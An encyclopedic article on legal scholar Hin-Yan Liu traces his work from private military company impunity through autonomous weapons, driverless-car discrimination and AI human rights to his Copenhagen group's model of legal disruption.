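# Hin-Yan Liu: from private military company law to AI governance in Copenhagen

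## Education, early posts and the thesis on private military companies

Hin-Yan Liu is an associate professor at the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Law, where he coordinates the Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption Research Group. He first studied companies that sell military services, then autonomous weapons, and later artificial intelligence and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). His university profile also lists work on the manipulation of minds and behaviour, the social effects of quantum AI and the governance of climate geoengineering.

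Liu earned a BA in psychology from the University of Alberta in 2005, a law degree from City, University of London in 2007, and an LLM in human rights law, with distinction, from University College London in 2008. Liu then completed a doctorate at King's College London in 2012. The doctoral project began as a master's dissertation, according to *Hin-Yan Liu, Law's Impunity*, Alain-Guy Sipowo's 2015 review of the resulting book. Penny Green, a criminologist who works on crimes by states, and Christopher Kinsey, a specialist in private security, supervised the thesis, which passed without amendments.

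Liu held early academic posts at King's and at the University of Westminster, and visited the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg on a postdoctoral scholarship. At the European University Institute in Florence he was first a Max Weber Fellow and then a Research Fellow, while also holding a permanent post at New York University's Florence site. The Max Weber fellowship is a postdoctoral position for people who received their doctorate within the previous five years (*MWP Newsletter 5*, 2013). Liu joined the Copenhagen faculty in 2015, and Hart published his thesis as *Law's Impunity* in September of that year.

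### Private military companies and the problem of accountability

A private military company (PMC) sells armed or military services, usually to states. The work includes guarding buildings, training soldiers and, in some cases, fighting. Impunity, the other term in the book's title, is the absence of legal consequences for a serious wrong.

The best-known case is the shooting at Nisour Square in Baghdad in 2007. Guards from Blackwater, an American company working for the US State Department, fired machine guns and grenade launchers at a crowd of unarmed people. They killed 14 civilians and wounded at least 17, according to the United Nations' Geneva news service (UN Geneva, 2020).

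The courts of the country where a crime happens would normally try it. In June 2004, however, the US-led occupation authority in Iraq issued Order 17, which gave contractors immunity from Iraqi legal process for acts performed under their contracts. The order stayed in force until the end of 2008. Micaela Frulli (2009) examined this immunity in detail in *Immunity versus Accountability for Private Military and Security Companies and their Employees*.

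American law also had gaps. The Supreme Court had ruled that courts martial could not try civilians unless Congress had declared war. Congress then extended military jurisdiction to contractors in "contingency operations", but the Pentagon did not issue guidelines for using this power until March 2008. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 let ordinary federal courts try contractors for crimes abroad if they worked for the Defense Department or in support of its mission, but Blackwater's contract was with the State Department. In October 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover contractors for any federal agency near a military operation, but it did not become law.

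Four men were nevertheless convicted in 2014, seven years after the shooting, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks abuses involving companies. It reports that Nicholas Slatten received a life sentence for first-degree murder, and that Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard each received 30 years for manslaughter. President Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020.

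### From a patchwork of law to law as the source

Such cases are usually explained by a shortage of law. That is still the official view at the United Nations, where the Working Group on the use of mercenaries (2022) described an "accountability and regulatory gap" and called for a binding treaty in *Access to justice, accountability and remedies for victims of mercenaries*.

Liu had already attacked a version of this view, the claim that PMCs operate in a legal vacuum, in *Leashing the Corporate Dogs of War* (2009), an article published during the doctorate. Liu laid out a patchwork of many rules that might apply to PMCs: international instruments against mercenaries, the contrasting domestic approaches of South Africa and the United Kingdom, the law of armed conflict, human rights law, and possible liability for war crimes. At that stage Liu proposed a fairly conventional remedy, holding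 states responsible for what PMCs do. But he conceded that this would not solve every problem, because a state's own army can also be for hire. The Indonesian military, for example, had sold its services to private interests.

In the book, Liu goes much further and proposes that ordinary legal processes "legalise impunity". If companies escape accountability even though there is no legal vacuum, the reason could be that nobody is applying the law, but Liu's explanation is that the law itself helps them escape. On this view, adding rules is not a remedy in itself, because new rules may work in the same way as the old ones.

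The first example is the law on mercenaries. Under Article 47 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person is a mercenary only if they meet every condition on a list, which includes taking a direct part in hostilities and doing so for substantial private gain. Someone who meets them all commits no crime under the article, but loses the automatic right to be treated as a prisoner of war. A later UN convention does criminalise mercenary activity, but it reuses most of the same definition. The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries acknowledges that these treaties normally don't cover PMCs, because their staff rarely meet the definition. Liu regards what PMCs do as mercenary activity in substance. The legal effort to marginalise private fighters therefore ended up defining an area in which companies could trade lawfully.

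This is one instance of what the book calls passive impunity. As Sipowo explains the term, impunity is passive when the law does not properly define the conduct it is supposed to govern, so no claim arises. Another instance concerns the starting of wars. Lawyers have discussed PMCs almost entirely under the rules on how to fight, although a company could also help launch an unlawful war. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, limits the crime of aggression to individuals, so the company itself cannot commit it.

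Liu also finds passive impunity in contract law and in the doctrine of command responsibility. Under the rule of privity, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a civilian whom a guard shoots cannot enforce the standards of conduct that a government and a PMC have agreed on, however strict they are. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, but it presupposes a vertical chain of command, and Liu describes PMCs as organised horizontally. These are ordinary, legitimate rules that work reasonably well in other settings.

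Active impunity arises when the law recognises a wrong and provides a way to bring it to court, but another legal rule blocks the claim. The clearest example is the maxim that a corporation cannot commit a crime, which still holds in some legal systems and in international criminal law. Civil claims face objections about jurisdiction and admissibility. Liu also includes practical barriers, such as the cost of suing across borders and the strong tendency to settle out of court.

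Much of Liu's material here comes from suits under the Alien Tort Claims Act, a US statute of 1789 that lets foreigners sue in federal courts over breaches of international law. Many of those breaches require the involvement of a state, so a claimant may have to show that the company was acting with one. But a close connection with the state can also defeat the claim, since companies sued in American courts have often argued, as Frulli records, that they deserve immunity because they were doing a government's work. Some courts have also dismissed such suits under the "political question doctrine", which reserves certain matters for the elected branches, while others have refused to.

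The last substantive chapter covers self-regulation, chiefly the Montreux Document of 2008, which restates the duties of states, and the International Code of Conduct of 2010, which companies sign. Liu accepts that codes can guide future behaviour but doubts that they can punish violations, and he expects self-regulation to fail as long as the industry sets the terms of its own supervision. He proposes making the bodies that oversee the codes collectively liable if they fail to supervise with due diligence.

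### What the reviewers accepted and disputed

The reviewers largely accepted the research and the diagnosis of failure. Shane Darcy (2016), in *Hin-Yan Liu, Law's Impunity*, called the monograph thorough and thought-provoking, and found its account of "law's failures and potentially counter-productive efforts" compelling. The claim Darcy praised, that law fails or may backfire, is slightly weaker and more familiar than Liu's claim that law produces impunity through its ordinary operation.

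Marcos Ferreira's *A Review of 'Law's Impunity'* (2016) went further, calling the book "an astonishing work". Ferreira singled out a paradox close to Liu's own, that international law aims to keep individuals from fighting for private gain while domestic law supports corporations that do so abroad. But Ferreira attributed this to "numerous gaps" in human rights law, the law of armed conflict and international criminal law. That explanation implies that there is too little law, and its use by such a sympathetic reader points to a difficulty with passive impunity, since an overly narrow definition can often also be described as a gap in the law. Liu can answer that "gap" suggests an oversight, whereas these exclusions follow from doctrines working as designed. This answer has some force, but the distinction matters less to a legislator, who would redraft the law in either case.

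The sharpest criticism came from Sipowo, who otherwise admired the book and thought its question should have come before most earlier research on PMCs. One complaint is that Liu relies on three cases of abuse: torture at Abu Ghraib prison, shootings in Iraq, and sex trafficking in Bosnia. All three involve American companies, and two come from the same war. The guards and interrogators were also mostly harming civilians or detainees away from the fighting, which makes the comparison with mercenaries doubtful. Later evidence helps Liu on the first point, since the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries has reported abuses by private security firms in prisons, migrant detention and mining areas. It gives less support to the argument about active impunity, which relies heavily on American statutes and courts. It is unclear how far that argument applies to other legal systems.

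Sipowo also found it paradoxical that Liu shows at length that existing rules cannot be used against a company as such, and then maintains that new rules are unnecessary. If no international mechanism exists for holding a corporation liable, it is hard to see how anyone could create one without making law. Katerina Galai reviewed the book favourably, praising its "brave and controversial vision", but came to a view similar to Sipowo's in separate research. Galai (2023), in *The use and regulation of private military companies*, identified the key gap as the lack of a corporate liability mechanism strong enough for grave international crimes. The critics seem to be right on this point, because Liu's argument is a good reason to distrust badly aimed rules but does not show that well-aimed ones would fail.

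### Bad law or weak enforcement?

Sipowo's remaining objection, which concerns the central argument of the thesis, is that Liu writes about law almost as if it had a will of its own, when states and legislatures make it and decide whether to apply it. On this view, the law may have been adequate all along and governments may not have cared to use it.

Frulli had tested something close to this six years before the book came out, and the findings partly support it. Order 17 in Iraq is the best example. Its wording covered only acts performed under a contract, though many people took it for blanket immunity. Frulli compared this limit with the functional immunity of state officials, which on a strict reading protects only acts within the official's mandate and on any reading does not excuse international crimes. A guard's contract does not include killing civilians. The Geneva Conventions and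 the UN Convention against Torture also require states to prosecute or extradite people suspected of war crimes or torture. On this reading, the order did not prevent an Iraqi prosecution for Nisour Square, but the readiness to bring one was missing.

The enforcement explanation is incomplete, however. Frulli argued that prosecutions were scarce because political will was lacking and so were rules giving courts jurisdiction. English criminal law applies mainly to offences committed in the United Kingdom. Dutch criminal law applied abroad only to Dutch nationals, so even a willing prosecutor might have been unable to charge a foreigner whom the Netherlands had hired.

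Liu's thesis is strongest on cases in which states write new law that blocks the courts. Neither weak enforcement nor missing rules describes these cases well. The United States signed agreements with 102 countries that barred them from surrendering Americans, including contractors, to the International Criminal Court. In 2003 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1497 gave states outside the court exclusive jurisdiction over their own personnel in the Liberia mission, without obliging them to investigate anyone. In both cases, the new law reduced accountability. Still, governments knew what these texts would do when they negotiated them, and they chose law as the tool. Law can also increase accountability. When Order 17 lapsed, a new agreement between Washington and Baghdad gave Iraq the primary right to try US contractors from January 2009.

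The book is therefore stronger on how impunity works than on why it persists. The Nisour Square case fits that reading, since existing law was enough to convict four men after years of prosecution, but a president then pardoned them. The pardon was a political choice and also an ordinary legal power of the kind that Liu counts as active impunity. UN experts objected that the Geneva Conventions oblige states to hold war criminals accountable even when they act as private security contractors.

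The same disagreement now applies to the treaty the UN experts want. States had not yet decided whether the new instrument would bind them when the Global Survivors Fund (2025), which seeks reparations for survivors of wartime sexual violence, published a briefing on the talks. If Liu is right, even a binding treaty could fail as the mercenary conventions did, either because its definition misses the companies or because it leaves immunities and jurisdiction to separate agreements.

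## From autonomous weapons to the power of AI over people

A state can hand over the use of force by hiring a company or by using autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Liu turned to these weapons next. According to his University of Copenhagen staff profile, *Hin-Yan Liu*, his research on AI "passed through" the debate on them.

In April 2014 the European University Institute, where Liu held his fellowships, hosted a two-day workshop on autonomous weapons. It led to *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), a Cambridge University Press volume that Liu edited with Nehal Bhuta, Susanne Beck, Robin Geiß and Claus Kreß, all professors of international or criminal law. Roboticists, philosophers, lawyers and sociologists took different positions on these weapons, which, according to the book, did not yet exist. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti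 argued that the weapons are unlawful because soldiers have a duty to exercise discretion. Geoffrey Corn treated the removal of humans from the loop as inevitable and asked how to manage it.

### The commander's two defences

Liu's own chapter, "Refining Responsibility", is about the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Liu thinks the term covers two different problems, and he explains them using the example of a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people. He later quoted the key passage in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

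A commander can say she could not foresee or control what an autonomous weapon did. Liu calls this the circumstantial problem, because it depends on how and where an army uses the weapon. More testing or a narrower area of operation would reduce it. But the commander can also say she did everything her position required. Liu calls this the conceptual problem, and better engineering does not remove it.

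The conceptual problem comes from a distinction Liu takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role responsibility means carrying out the duties of a position, while causal responsibility means having brought about a result. The two usually go together, so people treat them as one. When a soldier commits a massacre, the superior may be guilty of failing to prevent it, but the soldier who fired can also answer for the deaths. With an autonomous weapon there is no such soldier, so if the commander has fulfilled her role responsibility, nobody answers for the killing.

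Other writers propose to fill the gap with overlapping duties for designers, manufacturers, commanders and maintenance crews. Liu replies that the weapon could still kill the wrong people even if each of them performed those duties properly. He argues similarly in *Law's Impunity* that more rules do not necessarily produce more accountability. He also sees the opposite danger, that prosecutors who insist on finding somebody to blame may punish a person who had no real control. Liu describes this scapegoat as the nearest thing to an antonym of impunity.

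Neha Jain, whose chapter is next to Liu's in the volume, was more hopeful about existing law. In IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, the legal scholar John Danaher credits her with a thorough overview of doctrines that could fill the gap. More recently, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) objects that the gap has little to do with machines and attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, denies that there is a moral gap, even if there is a legal one.

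The point about institutions is convincing for the circumstantial problem, because when an army sends an unpredictable weapon into a village, somebody has approved that choice. The point works less well against the conceptual problem. Legislators could compensate victims' families by imposing strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm without proof of fault. Danaher raised this option with Liu in a podcast interview, *Liu on Responsibility and Discrimination in Autonomous Weapons and Self-Driving Cars* (2017). But a conviction for a serious crime normally requires a guilty mind, and in Liu's hardest case nobody has one. The gap therefore lies mainly in criminal law and is narrower than the general term suggests.

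In a 2019 editorial for the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*, *From the Autonomy Framework towards Networks and Systems Approaches*, Liu proposed that the debate about autonomous weapons should stop revolving around autonomy. According to the web page of the Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption Research Group, which Liu coordinates at the University of Copenhagen, the aim was to find new questions about military AI. Late that year, the government experts who discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced 11 guiding principles but could not agree on what "autonomy" meant, which was a practical reason to look for new questions.

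The word also excludes, among other things, software that draws up a list of targets for an officer to approve. A human decides on each attack, so the software is not an autonomous weapon, yet it may largely determine who dies. Bérénice Boutin, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, similarly complains that scholars and policymakers have concentrated on autonomous weapons and neglected other military uses of AI. The proposal fits poorly with Liu's own chapter, which had traced the problem to "discretional" autonomy, a machine's capacity to replace human decision-making. A network of people and software can spread responsibility so thinly that a gap appears even if no single machine has much discretion.

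### Driverless cars and the allocation of harm

After the weapons volume, Liu designed a course called RoboLaw at the University of Copenhagen because the same technologies were moving into civilian life. According to the university's *RoboLaw at UCPH*, the course began with concepts from internet law, then covered autonomous weapons, human rights and the control of AI. It ended with the governance of superintelligence and whether such technologies would end law's role in regulation.

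Driverless cars were Liu's main civilian example. He presented the argument at a conference in Aarhus in 2016, in *Structural Discrimination and Autonomous Vehicles*, and developed it in articles in 2017 and 2018. The 2017 article starts from the problem of the commander. Some writers wanted the person in the car to watch the road and intervene before a crash. Liu objected that the need to intervene might arise only once in two million kilometres, and that in simulations drivers needed up to forty seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings. A passenger could watch as attentively as anyone can and still fail to prevent the collision, and because she had fulfilled her duty, nobody would be held responsible for the harm, as in the commander's case.

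Liu then turned from single crashes to patterns. "Crash optimisation" means programming a car to cause the least harm when it cannot avoid a collision. Engineers and philosophers usually discussed it through the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose between letting a runaway tram kill several people and diverting it to kill one. Liu objects that this framing isolates one decision. Human drivers react in a fraction of a second and may each react differently, whereas a manufacturer can install one rule in a whole fleet. Self-learning cars may also arrive at the same behaviour without communicating, if they pursue similar goals under similar conditions.

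Liu discusses a case from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this happens 1,000 times a year, and that a collision kills 20% of riders with helmets and 40% of riders without. If human drivers swerve each way equally often, they hit 500 riders of each kind, killing 100 with helmets and 200 without. If every car instead follows the rule "hit the rider who is more likely to survive", the cars hit 1,000 riders with helmets and kill 200. Total deaths fall from 300 to 200, but deaths among the riders who took precautions double.

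Each of those decisions is defensible, and the rule saves 100 lives a year. But it also moves the whole burden onto one group, which never agreed to carry it. Liu calls this structural discrimination when the burden falls on people with particular characteristics. He gives several reasons why discrimination law may miss it. American courts have often required proof of discriminatory intent, even where the unequal effect was clear, and software has no intent. The group may also lack legal protection, because wearing a helmet or being a pedestrian with no access to a driverless car is not a characteristic like race or sex.

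The argument about intent is weaker outside the American cases that Liu cites. Many legal systems, including Britain's, also prohibit indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Danaher, in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, treats Liu's structural discrimination as a broader form of indirect discrimination. A claim would still be difficult, because the victims would have to belong to a protected group and the manufacturer could justify its rule by pointing to the lives it saved.

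Danaher also noticed that Liu's contrast assumes human drivers now make varied choices, so that their biases roughly cancel out. That may be true, but nobody has shown it, and drivers could easily share a bias, for instance towards protecting themselves. Danaher suggested randomising the cars' choices as a possible remedy. In the invented example, a coin toss would restore the even split but also bring back the 100 extra deaths. Liu considered randomness too, but called it a "lazy approach" that would merely move the problem elsewhere. He preferred wide public participation in designing the rules, including by people who would never use the cars, and firm limits on some systems.

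Liu imagined an "immunity device" as an example of a system he wanted to prevent. It is a transmitter that makes cars steer away from whoever carries it. In his scenario, a car manufacturer might first issue it to a few people whom society particularly wants to protect. Others would then want one, and since the device would be useless if everybody carried it, the makers would introduce ranks. In an unavoidable crash, the car would hit the person with the lower rank. Rich people already buy security, but this device would redirect danger to a stranger every time it worked, which a bodyguard does not usually do.

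The scenario is deliberately extreme, but risk can be unequal without it. Liu argues that manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour passengers, who are their customers, over pedestrians. He also expects cities to rebuild streets around driverless cars and push pedestrians off them, as jaywalking laws did in the last century. In the disability-rights brief *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, Moura examines bias in how the cars detect pedestrians, a more immediate source of unequal risk.

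In the 2017 article, Liu describes these patterns as a second level of responsibility gap. Even if a court could determine who was responsible for each crash, nobody would have to answer for the distribution. He suggests that those who benefit, namely the cars' users, programmers and manufacturers, should have a duty to justify the extra risk they impose on others. The duty would follow from imposing the risk, so a victim would not need to prove who directly caused a particular injury.

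### Human rights against technology

Liu examined the victim's side with Karolina Zawieska, then a researcher at PIAP, an industrial research institute for automation in Warsaw. *A New Human Rights Regime to Address Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Liu and Zawieska 2017) argues that the balance of power between people and their technologies is close to reversing. Engineers speak of a human "in the loop" who approves a machine's decisions. Liu and Zawieska see people as increasingly "under the loop", affected by the decisions but with little control.

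They argue that human rights law suits this situation badly. Its rights developed in response to abuses by governments. Freedom of assembly, for example, protects a crowd from the police but may do little about a technology that influences people in other ways. Human rights claims are also directed at the state and its agents. When a company uses AI, a victim faces two obstacles, because neither the company nor the machine is the usual defendant. Finally, human rights procedures work best when a particular act has directly injured an identified person. Harm from AI may build up from many small effects with scattered causes, and a court that examines them one at a time may find no violation.

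In *From responsible robotics towards a human rights regime* (2020), Liu and Zawieska propose a complementary set of human rights aimed specifically at harm from robotics and AI. They present rights as the other side of responsibility, so that where it is unclear who must answer for a harm, the law can start from what the injured person is owed. A person could assert these rights whatever the source of the harm, including where a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. The new rights would both protect people from interference and strengthen them against the technology, a distinction they compare to Isaiah Berlin's negative and positive liberty.

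A second regime could weaken the first, because governments are still the main violators of human rights and might welcome a theory that shifts attention to machines. Liu and Zawieska answer that they want to add protection without downgrading what exists. They borrow the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Adding a slice makes that less likely. They add that AI upsets the existing balance even when it only helps the state, because human rights law has always relied on other limits to state power. For example, a government is limited by needing thousands of officers to watch a city, and automated surveillance may remove that limit.

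In the cheese model, a new slice helps only if its holes are in different places from those in the existing slices. If the same courts applied the new rights and still required a direct cause and an identified victim, the holes would still line up. Liu and Zawieska do not say who would owe the duties or how a court would enforce them, and they describe how to reach their goal as an open question.

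Their account of existing law also needs correcting, because states already have a duty to protect people from private actors. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Liu quotes in the 2018 article, requires the law to guarantee "equal and effective protection against discrimination". Courts have applied the duty to technology as well. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the authorities had failed to protect a family from the fumes of a privately owned waste-treatment plant. A pedestrian could likewise argue that a government had violated her rights by letting manufacturers install a dangerous rule.

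This answers much of the complaint that human rights law reaches only the state, since the state can be made to regulate the company. It helps less with proving causation and identifying victims. Of the 200 riders with helmets who die in the invented example, about 100 would have died with human drivers too, and no family can prove which group its relative belonged to. The European Court faced a similar problem in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). It held that Switzerland had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change, but only on the claim of an association. It rejected the individual women's claims because they did not qualify as victims. So courts can deal with diffuse harm to some extent by letting organisations sue. Liu and Zawieska have a good case for changing the rules on proof and standing, but a weaker one for a separate regime.

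### AI as a problem of power

Liu drew these concerns together in *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He claims that AI creates a new kind of power relationship while weakening the procedures and institutions through which people resist power. The combination matters because a society might cope with a new source of power if it had strong courts and an active public, or with failing checks if it faced only the old sources.

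Liu describes AI's power over people at three levels. AI can displace everyday decisions about individuals and groups. It can change the direction in which a society develops, along with its rights and values. At the extreme, it can threaten humanity's existence. He relates these levels roughly to three forms of power distinguished by the theorist Steven Lukes: winning an open dispute, keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that no dispute arises. The third level fits only loosely, since a threat to human survival is quite different from influence over people's wishes. On resistance, Liu argues that AI weakens the means of checking power and gives people a sense of inferiority.

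Liu concludes that regulating AI as such may be too specific or may miss the point. He argues that lawyers who treat weapons, cars and surveillance as problems of power could bring separate debates together and would be less dazzled by the technology. Liu had relied on earlier work by Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, for the idea that courts recognise a harm as a wrong only if it breaks the law. Veitch (2025) has since reached a bleaker view, arguing that AI increasingly exceeds what even the most rigorous legal and political regimes can hold to account.

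Veitch also traces the development of AI to a combination of economic and legal power, which points to a weakness in Liu's vocabulary. "AI power" can mean power that a machine exercises or power that a company or government exercises through it. Sipowo had complained that *Law's Impunity* treated law almost as if it had a will of its own, and a similar complaint applies here. Manufacturers choose, or at least could change, the rule that sends every car towards the rider with the helmet, and a legislature can regulate manufacturers.

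## The Copenhagen research group and its model of legal disruption

Liu's papers on weapons, cars and human rights each dealt with a problem that existing law could not resolve well. In Copenhagen, he and several colleagues tried to work out what these problems had in common. They called it legal disruption, which occurs when a technology creates situations that existing law doesn't cover, makes the law contradict itself or stops it from working.

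### The group and its course

The Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption Research Group (AI-LeD) exists to "define and refine" the legal and governance questions that AI raises, according to the University of Copenhagen. Its members do not regard AI as a problem to be solved, or even as what regulation should target. Three of the group's four research strands continue Liu's earlier work on autonomous weapons, human rights and the unequal burdens that optimising systems create. The fourth concerns catastrophic and existential risks, including some that quite limited AI could pose. For example, undersea drones that could find missile submarines might weaken nuclear deterrence.

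Around 2020 the members included three heads of research centres, but Liu and a smaller circle of collaborators wrote the papers that define the group's approach. Matthijs Maas was Liu's doctoral student and became his main co-author. Léonard Van Rompaey, a postdoctoral researcher who also worked at a Copenhagen law firm, wrote an editorial on military AI with Liu and Maas. John Danaher, who was based in Galway and had interviewed Liu about the responsibility gap, also became a co-author. Sue Anne Teo was another of Liu's doctoral students.

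Maas has since built a career on the same subject. By 2023 he held posts at the Legal Priorities Project and at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Advanced AI governance*, published that November, Maas (2023) sorted the literature into work on the problems, work on who has the means to tackle them, and concrete proposals. He then published a 600-page book on the architectures of global AI governance. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of the book, reports that Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques, because many have both harmful and harmless uses, and prefers to focus on what AI systems can do. The review also calls it striking that the book never mentions an architect.

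Liu tested the group's ideas in the classroom. His RoboLaw course became a master's course called Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption, and three of its classes, from 2018 to 2020, commented on early versions of the group's model. The course description, University of Copenhagen's *JJUA55235U Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2023), warns that "there are no answers, no solutions". Students look for an anomaly that AI exposes and ask what it reveals about law in general. They also run some of the seminars, and the journal *Retskraft* published a collection of their final papers.

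It is unclear whether the group is still active. Liu's University of Copenhagen profile still names him as its coordinator, but most of that text dates from about 2021. The 2023 course description credits research "through the AI-LeD Research Group", while the matching sentence in University of Copenhagen's *JJUA55235U Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2025) credits only work at the law faculty. The faculty also has an apparently newer lab for coordinating research on law and AI. University of Copenhagen's *Legal AI Lab* describes it without mentioning Liu or AI-LeD, and nothing indicates that it replaced the group.

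### The case against regulating one application at a time

The group's main theoretical work is an article by Liu, Maas and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*. Liu and Maas wrote it with Danaher, Van Rompaey and two doctoral researchers from Graz, Luisa Scarcella in tax law and Michaela Lexer in labour law. They begin by criticising the habit of dealing with each use of AI as it appears, which they compare to whack-a-mole.

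Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, are one of their main examples. The technique emerged in 2017, and public debate soon focused on fake pornography and fake recordings of politicians. In the summer of 2019 Virginia banned the use of deepfakes for nonconsensual pornography, and California and China brought in their own bans that autumn. Liu and colleagues call such laws an important step but think the laws show what is wrong with the method.

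One fault is that legislators respond to publicity. They pass laws in response to shocking videos but give less attention to fake text, which may be more useful for political manipulation. Each law also deals with a symptom. Deepfakes have much in common with older forms of computer-driven propaganda, but without a general framework nobody considers the two together or can tell a superficial problem from a structural one. Near-term practical questions then draw attention away from indirect effects. The greatest danger may be that people stop believing genuine recordings, which a better detector of fakes would do little to prevent.

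A narrow law also depends on the technology staying the same. Early detection methods relied on people in deepfakes not blinking and having badly drawn teeth, but new techniques corrected both flaws within months. Liu and colleagues add a reason specific to AI: lawyers usually sort the world into people who act and objects that people use, and some AI systems fit neither category well.

They conclude that a common approach would be more consistent than separate regimes for cars, weapons and trading software. This is the least convincing part of the case because the laws have different purposes, even if the problems may have a common technical source. Traffic law tries to prevent all deaths, whereas the law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters, so a rule on machine error that suits one could be wrong for the other. The argument better supports comparing the fields than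 merging them.

Legal scholars already disagreed about how to make such comparisons. The American law professor Ryan Calo had proposed identifying the essential qualities of robots, such as their physical bodies and unpredictable behaviour, and deriving the legal problems from those. Jack Balkin of Yale replied that the important features depend on how people use a technology. A lawyer describing the internet in 1991 might have picked out cheap copying and communication, but by 1999 the pressing issues were filtering and surveillance. Liu and colleagues side with Balkin but object that he offers no way to rank the problems he finds.

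Their own model therefore covers only uses of AI that displace core legal assumptions, subvert legal principles or systematically distort how the legal system works. In a footnote, they give the private military company as an earlier example of such disruption, because it upset the rules on who controls the use of force and who is accountable for it.

### From a new possibility to a disruptive moment

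The model starts with affordances, the things a technology newly makes possible. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term for what an environment offers an animal, whether or not the animal notices. The designer Donald Norman later applied it to objects and stressed that a possibility nobody perceives is of little use. Liu and colleagues are interested in the gap between what a technology can do and what people perceive it can do, because people may discover some of its possibilities long after its invention.

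They adapt work by the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu to describe three obstacles that can keep an action from happening. An affordance is uninvented if people want to do something but lack the technology, as with copying a human mind onto a computer. It is unperceived if the action is possible but nobody has noticed, as with an undiscovered security flaw. It is unexploited if people know they could do it but hold back, usually for moral reasons. The article's example is using AI to make torture more effective.

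Each obstacle can be overcome at a different time, so one invention may disrupt the law repeatedly. When the article appeared, a proposal to connect AI to the control of American nuclear weapons had already overcome the first two obstacles, leaving only caution. If a government carried it out, lawyers would face new problems without any new invention.

A disruptive moment comes when people in the legal system recognise that the new behaviour, or the prospect of it, is a problem that the existing rules handle badly. It can be a single event, as the arrival of nuclear weapons may have been, or small strains can build up until the mismatch is obvious. The state can also cause the disruption, for example when police adopt facial recognition to enforce the criminal law and then find that it undermines other legal protections.

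### Development, displacement or destruction

Three things can then happen, separately or together. Drones, for instance, may require new privacy rules, give the police a new means of surveillance and help gangs smuggle drugs past the authorities.

In legal development, lawmakers or courts adapt the law from within. They may need a new rule because none exists, or a clarification because it is unclear which rule applies. Sometimes a rule has the wrong scope. For example, some scholars argue that American company law would allow a person to set up a company and leave an AI system in control of it, which the law's drafters presumably did not intend. A rule can also become obsolete. The human right to work assumes that society needs most people's labour, and very extensive automation would undermine that assumption.

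Legal displacement means that the authorities use technology instead of ordinary legal procedures to get the result they want. In the milder form, they automate the law, for example by using cameras to identify speeding drivers and a computer to issue the fines. In the stronger form, they replace legal rules by changing the surroundings so that people cannot do the forbidden thing or do not think of doing it. People then don't have to obey a rule and have no obvious opportunity to challenge one.

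Legal destruction means that attempts to regulate keep failing. Liu and colleagues distinguish the erosion of particular laws from a decline in the authority of law generally. Erosion occurs when the need for a new rule is clear but lawmakers cannot agree on one or cannot enforce it. Their example is cyberwarfare, where calls for a global treaty have run into political deadlock and the difficulty of proving who carried out an attack. Decline is rarer and would occur if technology gave many people the power to evade or defy the law, for instance by wearing patterns that stop surveillance cameras from detecting them.

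The outcomes also affect one another. A legislature may improve its statutes while officials move the real decisions into software, so that the improved statutes govern less. The article warns that lawyers can "win the legal battle, but lose the regulatory war". This is probably its most useful idea, because a lawyer who looks only at the statutes would not notice that they govern less.

### Deepfakes in the model

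The article's scattered remarks on deepfakes give a fairly complete illustration when put in order.

People have long wanted to forge evidence, so the first obstacle was technical. A new machine-learning method removed it by making convincing fake videos, or deepfakes, possible. Some uses were obvious at once, but a less obvious one was that a politician caught on camera could now dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. The politician can do this without any software, as long as the audience knows that deepfakes exist. This example shows why Liu and colleagues separate the disruption from the invention.

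The disruptive moment came when lawmakers saw that existing rules did not cover the new forgeries. Virginia's ban is legal development because it extended the law to conduct older rules had missed. Courts and human rights investigators have a harder problem because they rely on recordings. If they must prove that each one is genuine, some laws may become too expensive to enforce.

Displacement would occur if platforms filtered out suspected fakes automatically, much as YouTube's Content ID system looks for copyrighted material. A filter works faster than a court, but it may remove satire, and the satirist may never get a hearing. Destruction would begin with bans that nobody could enforce. In the worst case, constant forgery would help groups outside government contest the state's authority on questions of fact.

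The example also shows a drawback of the model, which ranks problems by how much they disturb the law. Pornographic deepfakes do serious harm to identifiable people, but a legislature can deal with much of the problem by amending a statute, so the issue hardly disturbs the legal system and may soon fall outside the model. Ranking problems this way may suit a legal theorist, but a legislator with limited time would also have to consider how many people are being hurt and how badly.

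### What the model leaves open

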